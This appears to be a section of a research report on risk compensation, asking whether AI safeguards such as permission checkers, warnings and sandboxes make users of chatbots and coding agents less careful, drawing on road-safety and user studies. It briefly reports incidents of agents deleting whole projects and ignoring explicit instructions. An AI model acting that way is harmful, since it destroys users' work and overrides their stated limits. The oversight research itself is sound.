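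The effect of airbags is harder to measure because drivers normally choose their own cars. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. Of these, 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to a car with antilock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to switch, so the researchers estimated the choice of car and the chance of an accident together. To separate the two, they used factors that should affect what people buy but not how they drive, such as insurance discounts.

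They found that neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and concluded that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips. The data hardly support such a firm conclusion. The state's accident records showed few serious accidents among these drivers, with only 16 in the original sample involving an evident injury or worse. The best estimate was that airbags reduced such accidents by 20%, but the margin of error ran from a reduction of about 70% to an increase of about 30%. That range is consistent with drivers offsetting all of the added safety or none of it.

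Their benchmark is uncertain too. They say in one place that engineers expected early airbags to reduce injuries by 20%, and in another that engineers expected up to 40% fewer accidents with an evident injury or worse. Airbags worked as expected if the right figure is 20%, but drivers used up half the benefit if it is 40%. Winston and colleagues also point out that careful drivers, who bought most of the devices, had the least danger to remove. These drivers needed to become only slightly less careful to use up the gain.

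Racing drivers have far more to gain from taking risks than ordinary drivers do. According to *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. This result and the NASCAR evidence that Trammell cites are about the closest the research comes to Peltzman's complete offset.

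Formula One drivers responded especially strongly to changes in their chance of surviving a crash, whereas ordinary drivers seem to adapt more to measures that prevent crashes. This may be because death is too unlikely to influence how most people drive to work. Evans thought that a $20 fine did more to control speed than the risk of being killed. But he also calculated that drivers in the Indianapolis 500 died 1,400 times as often per mile as drivers on ordinary roads, and at that level of risk, a better chance of surviving a crash may well change how people drive.

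Drivers can also take less care without believing they are less likely to crash. Car insurance doesn't prevent accidents, and drivers know that. Yet Cohen and Dehejia, whose study Vrolix reviews, estimated that traffic deaths rose by 2% for every percentage point by which compulsory insurance reduced the share of uninsured drivers. The evidence is more mixed for no-fault insurance, which limits how far injured people can sue the driver responsible. Some researchers found over 10% more fatal accidents, while others found no increase.

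### False security

Herms counted accidents for five years at 400 marked and 400 unmarked pedestrian crossings in San Diego, none of them with traffic lights or stop signs. Drivers hit 177 pedestrians on the marked crossings, killing 18, and 31 on the unmarked ones, killing 3. More people used the marked crossings, but the accident rate per pedestrian was still about twice as high there. Evans thought this clearly showed that a safety measure had made people less safe. It seemed to him that the markings made pedestrians feel secure without making drivers any more careful.

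Later studies suggest that he was right only about some crossings. Zegeer and colleagues compared 1,000 marked crossings in 30 American cities with 1,000 similar unmarked ones, allowing for the number of cars and pedestrians. On two-lane roads the markings made no significant difference. On wider roads with more than 10,000 vehicles a day, the marked crossings were more dangerous, and increasingly so as traffic grew. Koepsell and colleagues studied accidents to pedestrians over 65 and found that marked and unmarked crossings were equally safe where there was a signal or a stop sign. Without one, drivers were three times as likely to hit an older pedestrian on a marked crossing as on an unmarked one.

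The difference between marked and unmarked crossings was greatest for accidents in which a driver in the near lane of a wide road stops, the pedestrian steps out, and a car in the next lane hits them. Zegeer and colleagues suggest that the pedestrian may have stopped looking after the first car stopped. But the first car also hides the pedestrian from the second driver, so a careful person could have the same accident. In Los Angeles, pedestrian accidents fell by 61% at 104 junctions where resurfacing removed the markings. This gives some further support to the idea that the paint itself is a problem, although some people may have begun to cross elsewhere.

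The reverse happened in Sweden in 1967, when the country switched from driving on the left to the right. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at once, presumably because the change frightened people and they drove very carefully. Within a year the accident rate was back to where it had been. Iceland also had a large drop in deaths when it changed sides. Both cases suggest that drivers respond to how dangerous the road feels, and that the feeling wears off with practice.

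Extra information can also backfire. In Israel, engineers made green traffic lights blink for the last two or three seconds to warn drivers that the light was about to change. Crashes increased. Some drivers apparently took the warning as a signal to hurry, while others decided to go, then changed their minds and braked, and the car behind hit them. This can happen without a false sense of safety, because the drivers understood the signal but used it for something the engineers hadn't intended.

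Child-resistant medicine caps raise a different problem, because people can remove the protection themselves. Winston and colleagues mention parents who leave the hard-to-open caps off. They also mention parents who watch a baby less closely in a bath seat, or take less care to hide a cigarette lighter that has a safety catch. The economist Kip Viscusi called this kind of response to safety caps a "lulling effect", though critics have disputed it.

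Safety caps can lead to two kinds of carelessness. Parents who trust the cap may leave the bottle on the kitchen table, where the child has more chances to try it, while parents who find the cap a nuisance may leave it off. Suppose the cap would stop 80% of children's attempts to open a bottle. If parents leave it off a quarter of the bottles and change nothing else, it will stop only 60%, an offset of 25%. This can happen even if parents don't overrate the cap, because they may leave it off simply out of annoyance. Computer users may switch off a tiresome safeguard for the same reason.

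### Helmets, masks and pills

Findings about cycle helmets depend heavily on what researchers measure. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) had participants wear an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap, and presented the helmet only as a mount. The people in helmets took more risks in a laboratory task and scored higher on a measure of sensation seeking, even though the helmet couldn't have protected them from anything there.

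If this result is right, protection can make people bolder even when they don't calculate what it protects them from. That would fit poorly with Peltzman's theory, in which drivers take a particular risk more often because it has become less dangerous. But choosing in a laboratory is very different from choosing in traffic, and the evidence from actual cycling is mixed. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* reviews several studies. In one, helmets made no difference to cyclists' speed, and in another, men rode faster with a helmet but women didn't. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, found that helmets had reduced injuries and found little evidence of harmful effects.

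*Unhelmeted Riding, Drunk Riding, and Unlicensed Riding among Motorcyclists* reports that riders in Taiwan without helmets were more likely to be drunk or unlicensed, and presents this as evidence against risk compensation. The evidence is weak because people who obey the helmet law probably obey other laws too. Risk compensation is about whether the same rider behaves differently with a helmet on, which a comparison of different riders can't show. Repeals of American helmet laws offer a better test. Evans found that deaths rose about as much as expected from the loss of helmets, so riders did not make up for the lost protection by riding much more carefully.

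With face masks, people respond to protection that somebody else is wearing. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* reports that people come closer to a person in a mask, but that this offsets at most part of the mask's protection. Its authors complain that the debate over masks has confused risk compensation with risk homeostasis. People may well stand a little closer to someone in a mask without trying to restore the danger to its former level.

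Doctors have had a similar argument about whether pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), medicine that people without HIV take to avoid infection, leads to riskier sex. *Give PrEP a chance* questions whether risk compensation is a useful way to think about this, and distinguishes it from disinhibition. A person who is compensating accepts a certain level of risk in exchange for some benefit, whereas a disinhibited person, such as someone who is drunk, no longer cares about the risk. Better information about how well a protection works might therefore change the behaviour of someone who is compensating, but would do little for someone who is disinhibited. The article also calls Peltzman's results "erroneous". That is fair for his finding of a complete offset, but the Munich taxis show that smaller effects are worth taking seriously.

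Computers can create the same kind of reliance. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* considers search engines that look for signs of illness in what people type. If a company announces such a service, users may assume that it will tell them when to see a doctor, and so put off going even when they think they should. Yet only about 16% of users searched for their symptoms before their diagnosis, and a search engine can hardly detect an illness in someone who hasn't searched for it. The paper suggests that the service should warn people when it can't screen them. It argues that users might delay seeing a doctor but doesn't measure whether they do. Unlike a seat belt, which works the same way whether or not the driver trusts it, the service also depends on users to keep making the searches it needs.

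### Hedlund's four conditions applied to AI

Hedlund proposed four conditions for risk compensation: people notice the measure, it affects them, they have a motive to change their behavior, and they are free to do so. If any condition fails, people will probably not compensate, but they may not compensate even if all four hold. Seat belts are easy to notice and drivers are fairly free to speed, yet Evans estimated that drivers hardly respond to them.

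The first condition, visibility, depends on the kind of AI safeguard. Drivers can't see the steel beams inside their car doors, and there is no sign that they drive differently because of them. A filter that silently checks every answer is also invisible until it blocks something. Refusals are obvious, as are messages that a permission checker has blocked a command. Hedlund thought compensation especially likely when people get direct feedback, as drivers do from brakes and studded tyres. But drivers feel the tyres' grip at every bend, even when it is poor, whereas users see what an AI safeguard blocks and may not see what it misses until much later, if at all. The feedback is therefore likely to make the safeguard look better than it is.

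Hedlund's second condition is that the measure affects people, either by changing how the task feels or by changing how safe they feel. A permission checker directly changes how the task feels by removing the prompts that used to interrupt the work. Like antilock brakes, it makes the task easier as well as safer. A refusal makes the task harder, like an uncomfortable motorcycle helmet. It may also remind the user that the request was dangerous, just as Evans thought fastening a seat belt might remind drivers that they could crash. So we would expect users to compensate more for a checker that lets them work without interruption than for a model that often refuses, even if both prevented the same amount of harm.

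Motive probably explains more of the differences between the road studies than anything else. Racing drivers gain a great deal from a little more speed, and they seem to take enough extra risk to cancel any added safety. A commuter in a seat belt would save only a minute or two by driving faster, and hardly changes how they drive. Elvik similarly expects more adaptation where people can gain something by changing their behaviour. Someone who gives a coding agent a hundred instructions a day can save a lot of time by wording them loosely, and even more by not reading the agent's commands. Someone who asks a chatbot one question about a medicine saves only a few seconds by leaving out their age and the other drugs they take, so they are more likely to have forgotten these details than to be relying on a safeguard.

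The last condition is that people are free to change their behavior. Drivers have a lot of this freedom because police enforce most traffic laws loosely. AI users have even more, since they can type whatever they like and aren't penalized for being vague. An employer can forbid an agent to delete anything on a shared server, but the user can still write "clean up old branches". To restrict the user's behavior, the software would have to refuse to delete a branch until the user had named it.

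## What users expect an AI to catch

A safeguard can make users less careful only if they believe it protects them. The most direct way to measure this belief would be to ask people how many of a hundred instructions, each of which would destroy a colleague's work, they think the system would stop. Their answer would be the believed catch rate. Researchers have measured this belief less directly, by asking people how much they trust AI systems, how well they think they can spot trouble themselves, and what a chatbot ought to refuse.

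### Confidence and detection

For *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recruited 303 people online, nearly all of whom already used AI agents. Each participant had an agent's help with three tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering emails or comparing ways to travel. They didn't know that the researchers had arranged for the agent to go wrong as if an outsider had tampered with it, for example by recommending the wrong candidate or overstating how depressed a patient was.

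Before starting, 97.0% of participants said they trusted AI to do tasks correctly, though this includes people with only moderate trust. About 75% felt confident that they could spot problems, and 76% said they often checked an AI system's work. Some of this checking was shallow. One participant looked only for simple syntax errors and trusted the AI to get the logic right. Another checked the first few results and, if they matched, trusted the rest.

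Each participant received one of three kinds of warning. Some saw a disclaimer once, at the start. Others saw a small icon and a warning beside every reply from the agent. The rest had to acknowledge a pop-up warning before continuing whenever the agent's output was suspicious. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything in the output had seemed unusual or questionable.

With the disclaimer, 8.6% of people later reported noticing trouble. The figure was 20.0% with the standing reminder and 25.0% with the interrupting alert, a box that appeared at the right moment with a warning that something looked suspicious. The researchers counted "unsure" as noticing, so these figures are on the high side. Only 2.7% of people with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert could say what had gone wrong.

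Every group received a warning, so the study can't show how much the disclaimer helped. It probably helped very little, since only 24% of the people who received it noticed it. The text describes three groups of about 100 people, but the tables list 183 people with the disclaimer and 60 with each of the other warnings. The percentages may also count tasks rather than people. If they counted people, about 50 participants would have noticed something, but the paper elsewhere compares 85 who did with 218 who didn't. With groups of either size, the difference between the reminder and the alert could easily be chance, but the difference between the disclaimer and the alert is probably real.

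The alert worked best where people could check the agent's output quickly. Compared with the disclaimer, it raised detection from 6% to 40% for a cover letter and from 10% to 50% for a web search. For travel bookings and emails, which took more effort to check, detection rose only from 8–9% to 15%.

People who felt very sure they would spot problems noticed 8.0% of them, about the same as the 8.9% that less confident people noticed. Those who said they often checked did no better than those who said they didn't. People who had little trust in the agent during the task noticed problems about three times as often as those who trusted it more, but this may be because noticing a problem lowered their trust.

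The finding most relevant to risk compensation is that, among participants who missed the trouble, those who had seen the reminders or alerts were more likely to say afterwards that they trusted the agent more. One said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". Li and colleagues conclude that people often take a warning as a sign of a good system. If so, a warning can raise a person's believed catch rate even when it has just failed to help them. However, the researchers relied on what participants said about their trust and didn't test whether they then behaved less carefully.

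Trust in an agent is also different from trust in a safeguard. Someone may think the agent will rarely go wrong and have no opinion about what would happen if it did. The 97% figure shows that most people start out fairly trusting, which makes automation complacency likely, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous instructions they expect the system to stop.

### An assistant as a layer of security

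Software developers can use the same AI system to write code and to look for mistakes in it. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers, most of them freelancers, to write part of a web application that let users register, log in and save a list of websites. A third worked without AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security, then scored each working program by how many of five common weaknesses it avoided.

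Some developers treated Gemini as a safeguard. One said that having it review code "provides a layer of security", like another pair of eyes. Another trusted its code because they didn't know enough to tell whether it was insecure, and a third reasoned that the paid version must be good because it was paid for. Ten developers said they trusted Gemini's security suggestions, but 22 said they mistrusted them, and one had seen it propose storing passwords as plain text. On average, the developers who used Gemini rated their trust in it to write secure code at just over 4 out of 7, lower than their general trust in it.

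These developers were more divided than the participants in *Are You Sure?*, perhaps because programmers often see an assistant's code fail. Many also said they could judge the suggestions themselves or look them up elsewhere. How much people expect an AI to catch probably varies a great deal with what they know about the task.

The average security score was 1.8 without AI, 2.1 with the free version of Gemini and 2.3 with the paid version, and none of the differences was statistically significant. If relying on Gemini had made developers much more careless without otherwise helping them, we would expect lower scores in the groups that used it. Gemini's help could still have hidden a smaller loss of care, because the researchers saw only the finished code and not how people had worked.

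Developers in all three groups overestimated the security of their programs. They rated it between 5.2 and 5.5 on a seven-point scale, although the average program had about three of the five weaknesses. Developers without AI were nearly as overconfident as the others, so belief in Gemini's protection can't explain most of the overconfidence.

Gemini's help was also uneven. About 40% of the programs written without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with about 19% of those written with it. But around 95% of programs in every group were open to forged requests, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend. Only four developers mentioned guarding against this, and none reported difficulty doing so. A developer whose password code Gemini had just corrected might well have assumed it would catch the other weakness too.

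### What people think a chatbot should refuse

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, came closer to asking about refusals. They showed 480 Americans a series of questions to a chatbot and gave them a motive to imagine for each. For instance, someone asking how to light a fire without matches might be going camping or want to destroy evidence. The chatbot's response ranged from a flat refusal to a full answer, and participants rated how ethically appropriate it was.

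The type of response explained about 22% of the variation in these ratings, while the motive explained almost none. The researchers infer that what a chatbot does shapes what people think it should do. If so, a chatbot that answers a dangerous question may also leave the user thinking there was nothing wrong with asking it.

The study is only weak evidence for this, however. Participants found full answers much more helpful and may have rated them as appropriate partly for that reason. They were also only imagining the malicious motives. And the researchers worded the questions to look harmless, which made a full answer easier to defend than it would be for an openly dangerous request.

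Participants said which kinds of request chatbots should refuse, such as those for private information or those that could lead to physical harm. But people can think a chatbot *should* refuse a request without expecting it to. Likewise, the 61% of participants in *Are You Sure?* who wanted real-time warnings did not necessarily think they already had them.

### How silence becomes a signal

A safeguard that sometimes gives warnings also changes what people conclude when it gives none. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people often draw conclusions from what someone leaves out of a conversation. If you ask a colleague to look over a contract and she mentions only a misspelled name, you will probably assume that the rest is fine, even though she may have read only the first page.

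Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, tested this kind of inference with news headlines. They asked 5,271 people to judge the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Half the participants saw no labels. For the other half, six of the false headlines carried a warning that fact-checkers disputed them.

The warnings lowered the average believability rating of the labelled headlines from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. But false headlines without a warning rose to 0.229, slightly higher than if no headlines had carried warnings, and true headlines gained about as much. The researchers call this the implied truth effect. It was very small, but about a third as large as the effect of the warnings. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing warning meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

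A second experiment, with 1,568 people, produced larger effects. This time, one group saw a red "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines, and participants said whether they would consider sharing the headlines. People who saw no stamps would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. People in the group with stamps would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones.

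We can calculate from these figures that willingness to share false headlines would have fallen to about 19.5% overall if the stamps had not affected how people treated the other headlines. It actually fell to about 21.1%, so the implied truth effect cancelled only about 16% of the expected benefit.

This can happen even when people understand the labels. In the second experiment, the researchers explained that both true and unchecked headlines would appear without a stamp. Half of all the headlines were true. Because three quarters of the false ones were stamped, the share rose to 80% among unstamped headlines. Participants were right to trust unstamped headlines more, but they also trusted the few false ones among them too much.

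Pennycook and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. In a simplified version of their model, fact-checkers examine a share q of all headlines and never make mistakes. True headlines are therefore never labelled, and a false headline goes unlabelled only if nobody checked it, which happens with probability 1 − q. A missing label thus multiplies the odds that a headline is false by 1 − q.

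The model also predicts that labelling the headlines fact-checkers have verified as true would remedy the implied truth effect. A headline would then be unlabelled only if nobody had checked it, which is equally likely whether it is true or false, so readers could no longer infer anything about its accuracy from a missing label. In the second experiment, the researchers showed a third group "TRUE" stamps as well as "FALSE" ones, and the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly.

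Warnings can also make people doubt true information. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) describes earlier work in which general warnings about false news lowered belief in true news as well. According to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), Hoes and colleagues found that measures against misinformation made people more suspicious of authentic information. The effect may depend on what the warning refers to. A general warning gives people a reason to doubt everything, while a label on one item suggests that someone has checked the others.

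If AI users reason the same way, those who read a notice that "AI can make mistakes" should become slightly more careful about everything. A message that a permission checker has blocked one command should make users more confident about the commands it let through. This extrapolates from findings about headlines, and some users may instead see a blocked command as a sign that the agent is unreliable.

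### What a user can learn from an unblocked action

The same reasoning applies to a permission checker. Suppose that a share p of an agent's proposed actions are dangerous, and that the checker catches a share c of these. If it never blocks a safe action by mistake, the chance that an unblocked action is dangerous is

p × (1 − c) / [p × (1 − c) + (1 − p)]

The table is based on 1,000 actions, 100 of which (10%) are dangerous. Its three catch rates come from studies described later, and the lower two are from research on vague instructions.

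| Catch rate | Dangerous actions blocked | Dangerous actions that run | All actions that run | Chance that an unblocked action is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 89 | 11 | 911 | 1.2% |
| 46% | 46 | 54 | 954 | 5.7% |
| 7% | 7 | 93 | 993 | 9.4% |

If an AI catches 89% of dangerous actions, its silence is good evidence that an action is safe, because the estimated chance of danger falls from 10% to 1.2%. If it catches 7%, the estimate falls to 9.4%, so the user learns almost nothing. The user can't tell these cases apart, since the action runs without interruption in both. Someone who assumes a catch rate of 89% when it is really 7% will underestimate the danger almost eightfold.

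The error grows as the number of actions increases. If each action's risk is independent of the others, the chance that ten unblocked actions include at least one dangerous one is 11% at the higher catch rate and 63% at the lower. Occasional false blocks would hardly change these figures. If the checker also stopped 1% of safe actions, the first risk in the table would still be 1.2%.

Experience with a weak checker can mislead users further instead of revealing the weakness. A checker with a 7% catch rate would block only 7 of the 1,000 actions. A user who believed that it caught 89% would conclude that only about 8 had been dangerous and that it had missed just one, when it had actually missed 93. A checker that rarely blocks anything makes the agent look safe, unless the user finds out about the damage in some other way.

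The checker may also never have examined the action, as with most edits inside the project folder in Claude Code's auto mode. A user who doesn't know this may assume that the checker approved those edits. The catch rate that matters to the user is therefore the share of dangerous actions that reach the checker, multiplied by the share of those that it stops. If half of all dangerous actions reached the checker and it stopped 89% of those, the overall rate would be about 45%.

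The calculation holds the share of dangerous actions at 10%. If users respond to the silence by wording their instructions more loosely, that share may rise. At 20%, an unblocked action would be dangerous 2.7% of the time with the better checker and 19% of the time with the worse one, and users would have no more warning than before.

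## Whether protected users give riskier instructions

The central question about risk compensation with AI is whether people word their instructions less carefully when they expect a safeguard to catch their mistakes. Researchers have theorized about this more than they have tested it. *The Mirage of Safety* (Abouzahra, 2026) hypothesizes an "AI Guard-Down Effect", in which people become less vigilant when they leave an AI agent to interpret risks for them, but does not measure it.

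A direct test would vary only what users are told about blocking, with the same agent, task and real safeguard for everyone, and measure how dangerous or vague their instructions are. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest ones are about privacy, where the danger comes from the information people type in.

### Experiments on privacy

In one of these studies, *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group's answers went to the researchers as written. The second group could edit the transcript afterwards, and the third could edit it with help from an AI system that pointed out names, dates, employers and other identifying details. Notices during the interview told both editing groups how they would be able to edit their answers, so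 people expecting the AI's help had a reason to be less careful.

The researchers didn't test whether expecting an AI check made people disclose more, but the published averages allow a rough check. The final transcripts contained 0.107 identifying details per message in the group with AI help and 0.247 in the group that couldn't edit. Editing with AI help removed 41.2% of the details, so people in that group must originally have typed about 0.18 per message, about a quarter less than the group that couldn't edit. People who could edit without help originally typed about 0.25. Expecting an AI check doesn't seem to have made people disclose more, and it may have made them more guarded.

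There are other possible reasons for this. A notice about a privacy check also reminds people that privacy matters. The group that couldn't edit may have expected to, because the consent form mentioned editing before the researchers assigned anyone to a group. Nobody had yet seen the AI catch anything. The researchers want to see people go through several interviews, in case experience with the check changes how safe they feel and what they disclose.

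An older experiment suggests the opposite. According to *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), Brandimarte and colleagues gave some people explicit control over which of their survey answers would be made public, and these people disclosed more sensitive information. This is close to risk compensation, since people typed riskier things when they felt better protected. But they were relying on their own later decisions rather than on a machine to stop them.

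A safeguard may instead make users more careful. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) describes a study of ten computer science students who used a chatbot first without a privacy panel and then with one. When a student tried to send a message containing certain personal details, the panel appeared, highlighted them and offered to disguise them. The researchers designed it to ignore other sensitive details, such as health and financial information. The panel made students more aware of privacy, and they also protected information by hand rather than relying on the panel alone. Ten students are too few to show how common this is, and practice may have contributed because they all used the panel second.

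These results are compatible if the effect depends on how the protection appears to the user. The panel repeatedly showed students what they were about to give away, while control over publication gave people a reason to put off worrying. A permission checker that lets most actions run silently is more like control over publication, so the students' extra care is weak evidence about how people use coding agents.

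### How to run the missing experiment

Suppose researchers ask programmers to have an agent tidy up a practice project that contains some of a colleague's files. The programmers earn a bonus for finishing quickly and lose part of it if the agent destroys anything the colleague needs. The researchers randomly tell each programmer that nothing will block a harmful action, that a checker blocks about half of such actions, or that it blocks about nine in ten.

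The researchers would collect each programmer's first instruction before the agent acts on it, since people would learn something about the real checker from a block or an accident. To measure danger, they could give every instruction to the same unprotected agent many times, each time in a fresh copy of the project, and count how often it destroys something. Raters who don't know what the programmers heard could separately judge how vague each instruction is, because a fairly precise instruction, such as "delete every branch older than a month", may still be disastrous.

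Afterwards, the programmers would estimate how many of a hundred harmful actions the system would stop, since asking beforehand might make them think about safety. If the estimates hardly differ between groups, people didn't believe what they were told, and similar instructions from all three groups wouldn't be evidence against risk compensation.

A permission checker usually replaces permission prompts, so the experiment also has to separate the effect of feeling protected from the effect of being interrupted less. Half of each group could work with an agent that stops for approval and half with one that doesn't. Programmers are compensating for risk if they write looser instructions when they expect more blocking and the prompts stay the same. If their instructions become looser whenever the prompts disappear, regardless of what they have heard about blocking, they are responding to convenience.

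Even a modest increase in dangerous instructions would be worth detecting. Suppose 20% of instructions are dangerous among programmers who expect no blocking and 30% among those who expect a 90% catch rate. With one instruction from each person, researchers would need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the illustrative model of careless requests, this increase corresponds to a response strength, e, of about 0.18. If the checker really stopped 80% of the accidents that dangerous instructions would otherwise cause, accidents would fall by 70% overall instead of 80%, an offset of 12.5%.

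Anthropic could study this in its own records without running an experiment. In August 2026, it made auto mode the default on several plans but left it optional for Enterprise customers, whose default it planned to change about a month later. If instructions became vaguer on the first plans but not among Enterprise customers, auto mode would be a likely cause. However, the change added the checker and removed most of the prompts at the same time, so this comparison couldn't show whether users were responding to the protection or the convenience.

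### What experienced users do differently

Without such a test, the best evidence is how people use agents at work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies have built on Anthropic's models. New users of Claude Code ran about 20% of sessions with full auto-approval, in which the agent never stops to ask permission, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.

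Growing carelessness could explain both changes. Users whose agent has behaved well might stop reading its commands and let everything run. They would then miss mistakes they once would have stopped at an approval prompt, and have to interrupt the agent after it has gone wrong. If so, the rise in interruptions means that users are catching problems later. Users still interrupt fewer than one turn in ten.

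Anthropic thinks it more likely that users change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve actions one at a time and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it needs redirecting. Experienced users may also have a better sense of when to step in. A manager might treat a capable employee the same way, and it can be safer than approving every step without reading it.

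A simple calculation gives this a little support. If the interruption rate within each kind of session stayed the same, and the overall rate rose only because more sessions ran with auto-approval, then users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and only 1% in the others, assuming all sessions had the same number of turns. That would mean they watched the agent fairly closely in auto-approved sessions. If the real gap is smaller, experienced users must be interrupting more often within at least one kind of session. In either case, users don't seem to have simply stopped watching.

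But users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching something dangerous. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, 32% of interruptions were to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, and 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had already got enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. The missing context suggests that some users begin with an incomplete instruction and fill in the rest as they go. This works well when the agent is editing a draft, but a correction comes too late if the agent has already deleted a colleague's branch.

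Greater trust may also be justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Someone who gives a better agent more freedom may be taking no more risk than before. Users who had a bad experience may also have quit Claude Code before becoming experienced, which would make experienced users look more trusting even if nobody had changed.

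For risk compensation, the most important fact about these figures is that Anthropic published them in February 2026, a month before it released auto mode. People who chose full auto-approval were giving up a safeguard, and no permission checker replaced it. The figures therefore show users handing over more control as they gained experience, but not because they believed something would block the agent's mistakes. The figures also don't show whether anyone's instructions became vaguer or more dangerous.

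### More work means more exposure

Anthropic later reported that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, which uses a permission checker, submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Even if each change is no riskier than before, more changes give an agent more opportunities to do damage.

The extra changes matter only if the checker is weak. With 25% more changes, the checker has to reduce accidents per change by 20% to keep the total from rising. If it reduces them by 80%, the total still falls by 75%, so the extra changes offset only about 6% of the checker's benefit. A company may well consider that worthwhile, since it also gets the extra work.

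Auto mode may not have caused the whole increase, because these users chose to adopt it. Developers who had a lot of routine work, or who were unusually enthusiastic about agents, would probably have submitted more changes anyway. One customer, Garner Health, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, and a before-and-after comparison there would be less affected by this problem. But higher output wouldn't show that people had become careless, since a programmer who no longer has to answer prompts can get more done with the same instructions.

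### Giving up protection for convenience

Many users took more risks even without new protection. Before auto mode became the default, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, a typed instruction that can do almost anything on the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules approving some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules let the agent run practically any code.

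The 62% may include people who clicked only once, on something harmless, but a quarter of all sessions is hard to dismiss. Anthropic had offered auto mode since March, so some of these users could have had fewer interruptions without giving up every check. Convenience is enough to explain why they started working this way, even if they didn't believe in any safeguard.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. The researchers think such users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Nobody knows how many auto-approved sessions caused no harm, so we can't tell from these reports how much auto-approval raises the risk.

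One user wanted an agent to clean up duplicate files, but the software's deletion protection prevented this. The user switched the protection off, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Like the parents who leave child-resistant caps off medicine bottles, this user gave up protection because it was a nuisance. Sandboxes can also frustrate users by blocking legitimate work, such as running a program's tests. When the software repeatedly offers to run a blocked command outside the sandbox, some users disable the sandbox.

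Careful wording would not have prevented all of this damage. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all of the project's code. Another agent deleted files when asked to rename them. Zhong and colleagues found mistakes by the AI model in 168 of the 290 reports, including 56 in which it failed to follow explicit instructions. After such experiences, users may decide that precise wording doesn't help much and write looser instructions without feeling any safer.

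Convenience and risk compensation overlap as explanations, since the drivers in Peltzman's theory also give up safety for something they want. But if a safeguard improves without saving the user any effort, risk compensation predicts looser instructions, while convenience alone predicts no change in behaviour. We can't tell from the figures on waived permissions which explanation is right, because users who turn off the prompts lose protection and save effort at once.

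If convenience is the main cause, a permission checker may do more good than the theory of risk compensation suggests, because it restores some protection for users who have already switched off the prompts. Anthropic says that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks completely, so their realistic alternative to a permission checker was no check.

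### What programmers say about being protected

Programmers say that protection affects what they let AI agents do. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 55.1% said they were more likely to grant an agent's request when safeguards limited risky actions, and 82.2% said so when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, such as a sandbox.

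Three of the interviewees also said they paid less attention when the agent was working in a controlled environment. This is the clearest evidence of risk compensation among users of AI agents, because these three linked their reduced attention to the protection. Paying less attention may be sensible, since reading each command matters less when the agent can do less damage.

The survey doesn't measure how much less careful people become. Respondents ticked statements drawn from the interviews, and someone slightly more willing to grant a request would tick the same box as someone who approves everything. Its questions were also about granting permission, which happens after the user has given an instruction. A programmer might approve more commands inside a sandbox but still describe the task as precisely as before.

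The same people gave many reasons for taking less care that were unrelated to protection. One interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work had the agent generate it, tested that it worked and didn't read any of it. Another complained that stopping to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. In the survey, 42.1% said that fatigue, lack of time or too much information sometimes led them to skip or shorten their review of the agent's reasoning. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or deadlines rather than a real preference for giving the agent more freedom.

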